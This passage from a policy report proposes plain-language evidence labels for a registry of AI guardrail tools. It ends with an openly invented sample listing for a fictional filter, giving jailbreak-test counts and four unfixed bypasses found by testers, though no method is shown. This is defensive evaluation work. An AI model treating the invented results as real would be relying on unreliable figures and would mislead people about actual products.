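
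### Whether tiers help

One possible compromise is a tiered registry, which admits almost any tool but labels each one by the strength of its evidence, using something like the ladder of evidence for guardrails. This works only if buyers notice and understand the labels.

Past cases suggest that buyers ignore tiers, but only indirectly, because none of them measured what buyers read. BBB offered a "reliability" seal that involved less scrutiny of each member than its privacy seal. The reliability seal attracted some 50,000 members, about 80 times the number of certificates the privacy programme had issued. In a separate analysis, Edelman found these members somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal. If customers had clearly valued the stricter seal, more companies would probably have put up with the delays to get it. Sellers of payment terminals also blurred the difference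 between "evaluated" and "certified", and IBM's customers overlooked what their top-level certificate left out.

The CMVP's statuses are a more hopeful example because each has a consequence. A US agency may put an Active module in a new system but not a Historical one, so its staff have to look up the status. A company could set a similar rule for guardrails, letting staff try any listed tool on invented data but requiring an independent test before they use one with customers. The rule should name the kind of test as well as the tier. Otherwise staff could treat the tier as general approval and use a guardrail tested only on typed messages to protect an agent that reads email.

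The labels should also be in plain words. "Bronze" sounds like an award, even if it means nobody has tested the tool. "Not tested" is harder to misread, and a tool with that label should not get a badge for its website.

A registry can test whether buyers understand its labels before relying on them. It could show 200 buyers the same listing, with a tier name for half the buyers and a plain sentence about the tests for the other half, and ask whether anyone has tested the tool on retrieved documents. If 40% of buyers in general would answer correctly with one version and 60% with the other, an experiment of this size has about a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

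### A sample listing

The listing below shows how the imaginary filter Sieve might be listed in April 2027, after the vendor fixed the filter's weakness on counterfeit medicines. The laboratory and all the results are invented. The first line gives the main limits, so a buyer who reads nothing else will see them, and a link leads to the full scope statement. The last line gives the vendor a short, accurate sentence to advertise with, since any vendor will want to shorten the result.

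| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| In short | Tested on typed messages in English and Spanish. Not tested for protecting AI agents |
| Tool | Sieve 3.2.2, cloud service, default threshold of 0.7 |
| Who tested it | Northfield Laboratory, which the registry drew at random from four accredited laboratories |
| Who paid | The vendor paid the registry a flat $20,000, due whatever the result. The registry paid the laboratory |
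| When | Full test of version 3.2.1: 5–16 October 2026. Short retest of version 3.2.2: 30 March 2027. The listing expires on 16 October 2027 |
| What the laboratory tested | Version 3.2.1: 1,200 direct harmful requests, 800 jailbreaks, 3,000 harmless prompts and five days of attempts by two testers. Version 3.2.2: 100 new requests about counterfeit medicines and a sample from every other category |
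| What failed | Version 3.2.1 missed 72 direct requests and 232 jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 24 harmless prompts. The two testers found four further ways past it, which the vendor has not fixed. Version 3.2.2 missed 7 of the 100 requests about counterfeit medicines |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, attachments, retrieved documents, the model's replies, attacks spread over several messages, customers' own rules. Nobody has run the full test on version 3.2.2 |
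| What the vendor may advertise | "Northfield Laboratory tested Sieve on typed English and Spanish messages. See the listing for what it missed." The vendor may not write "approved" or "certified" |
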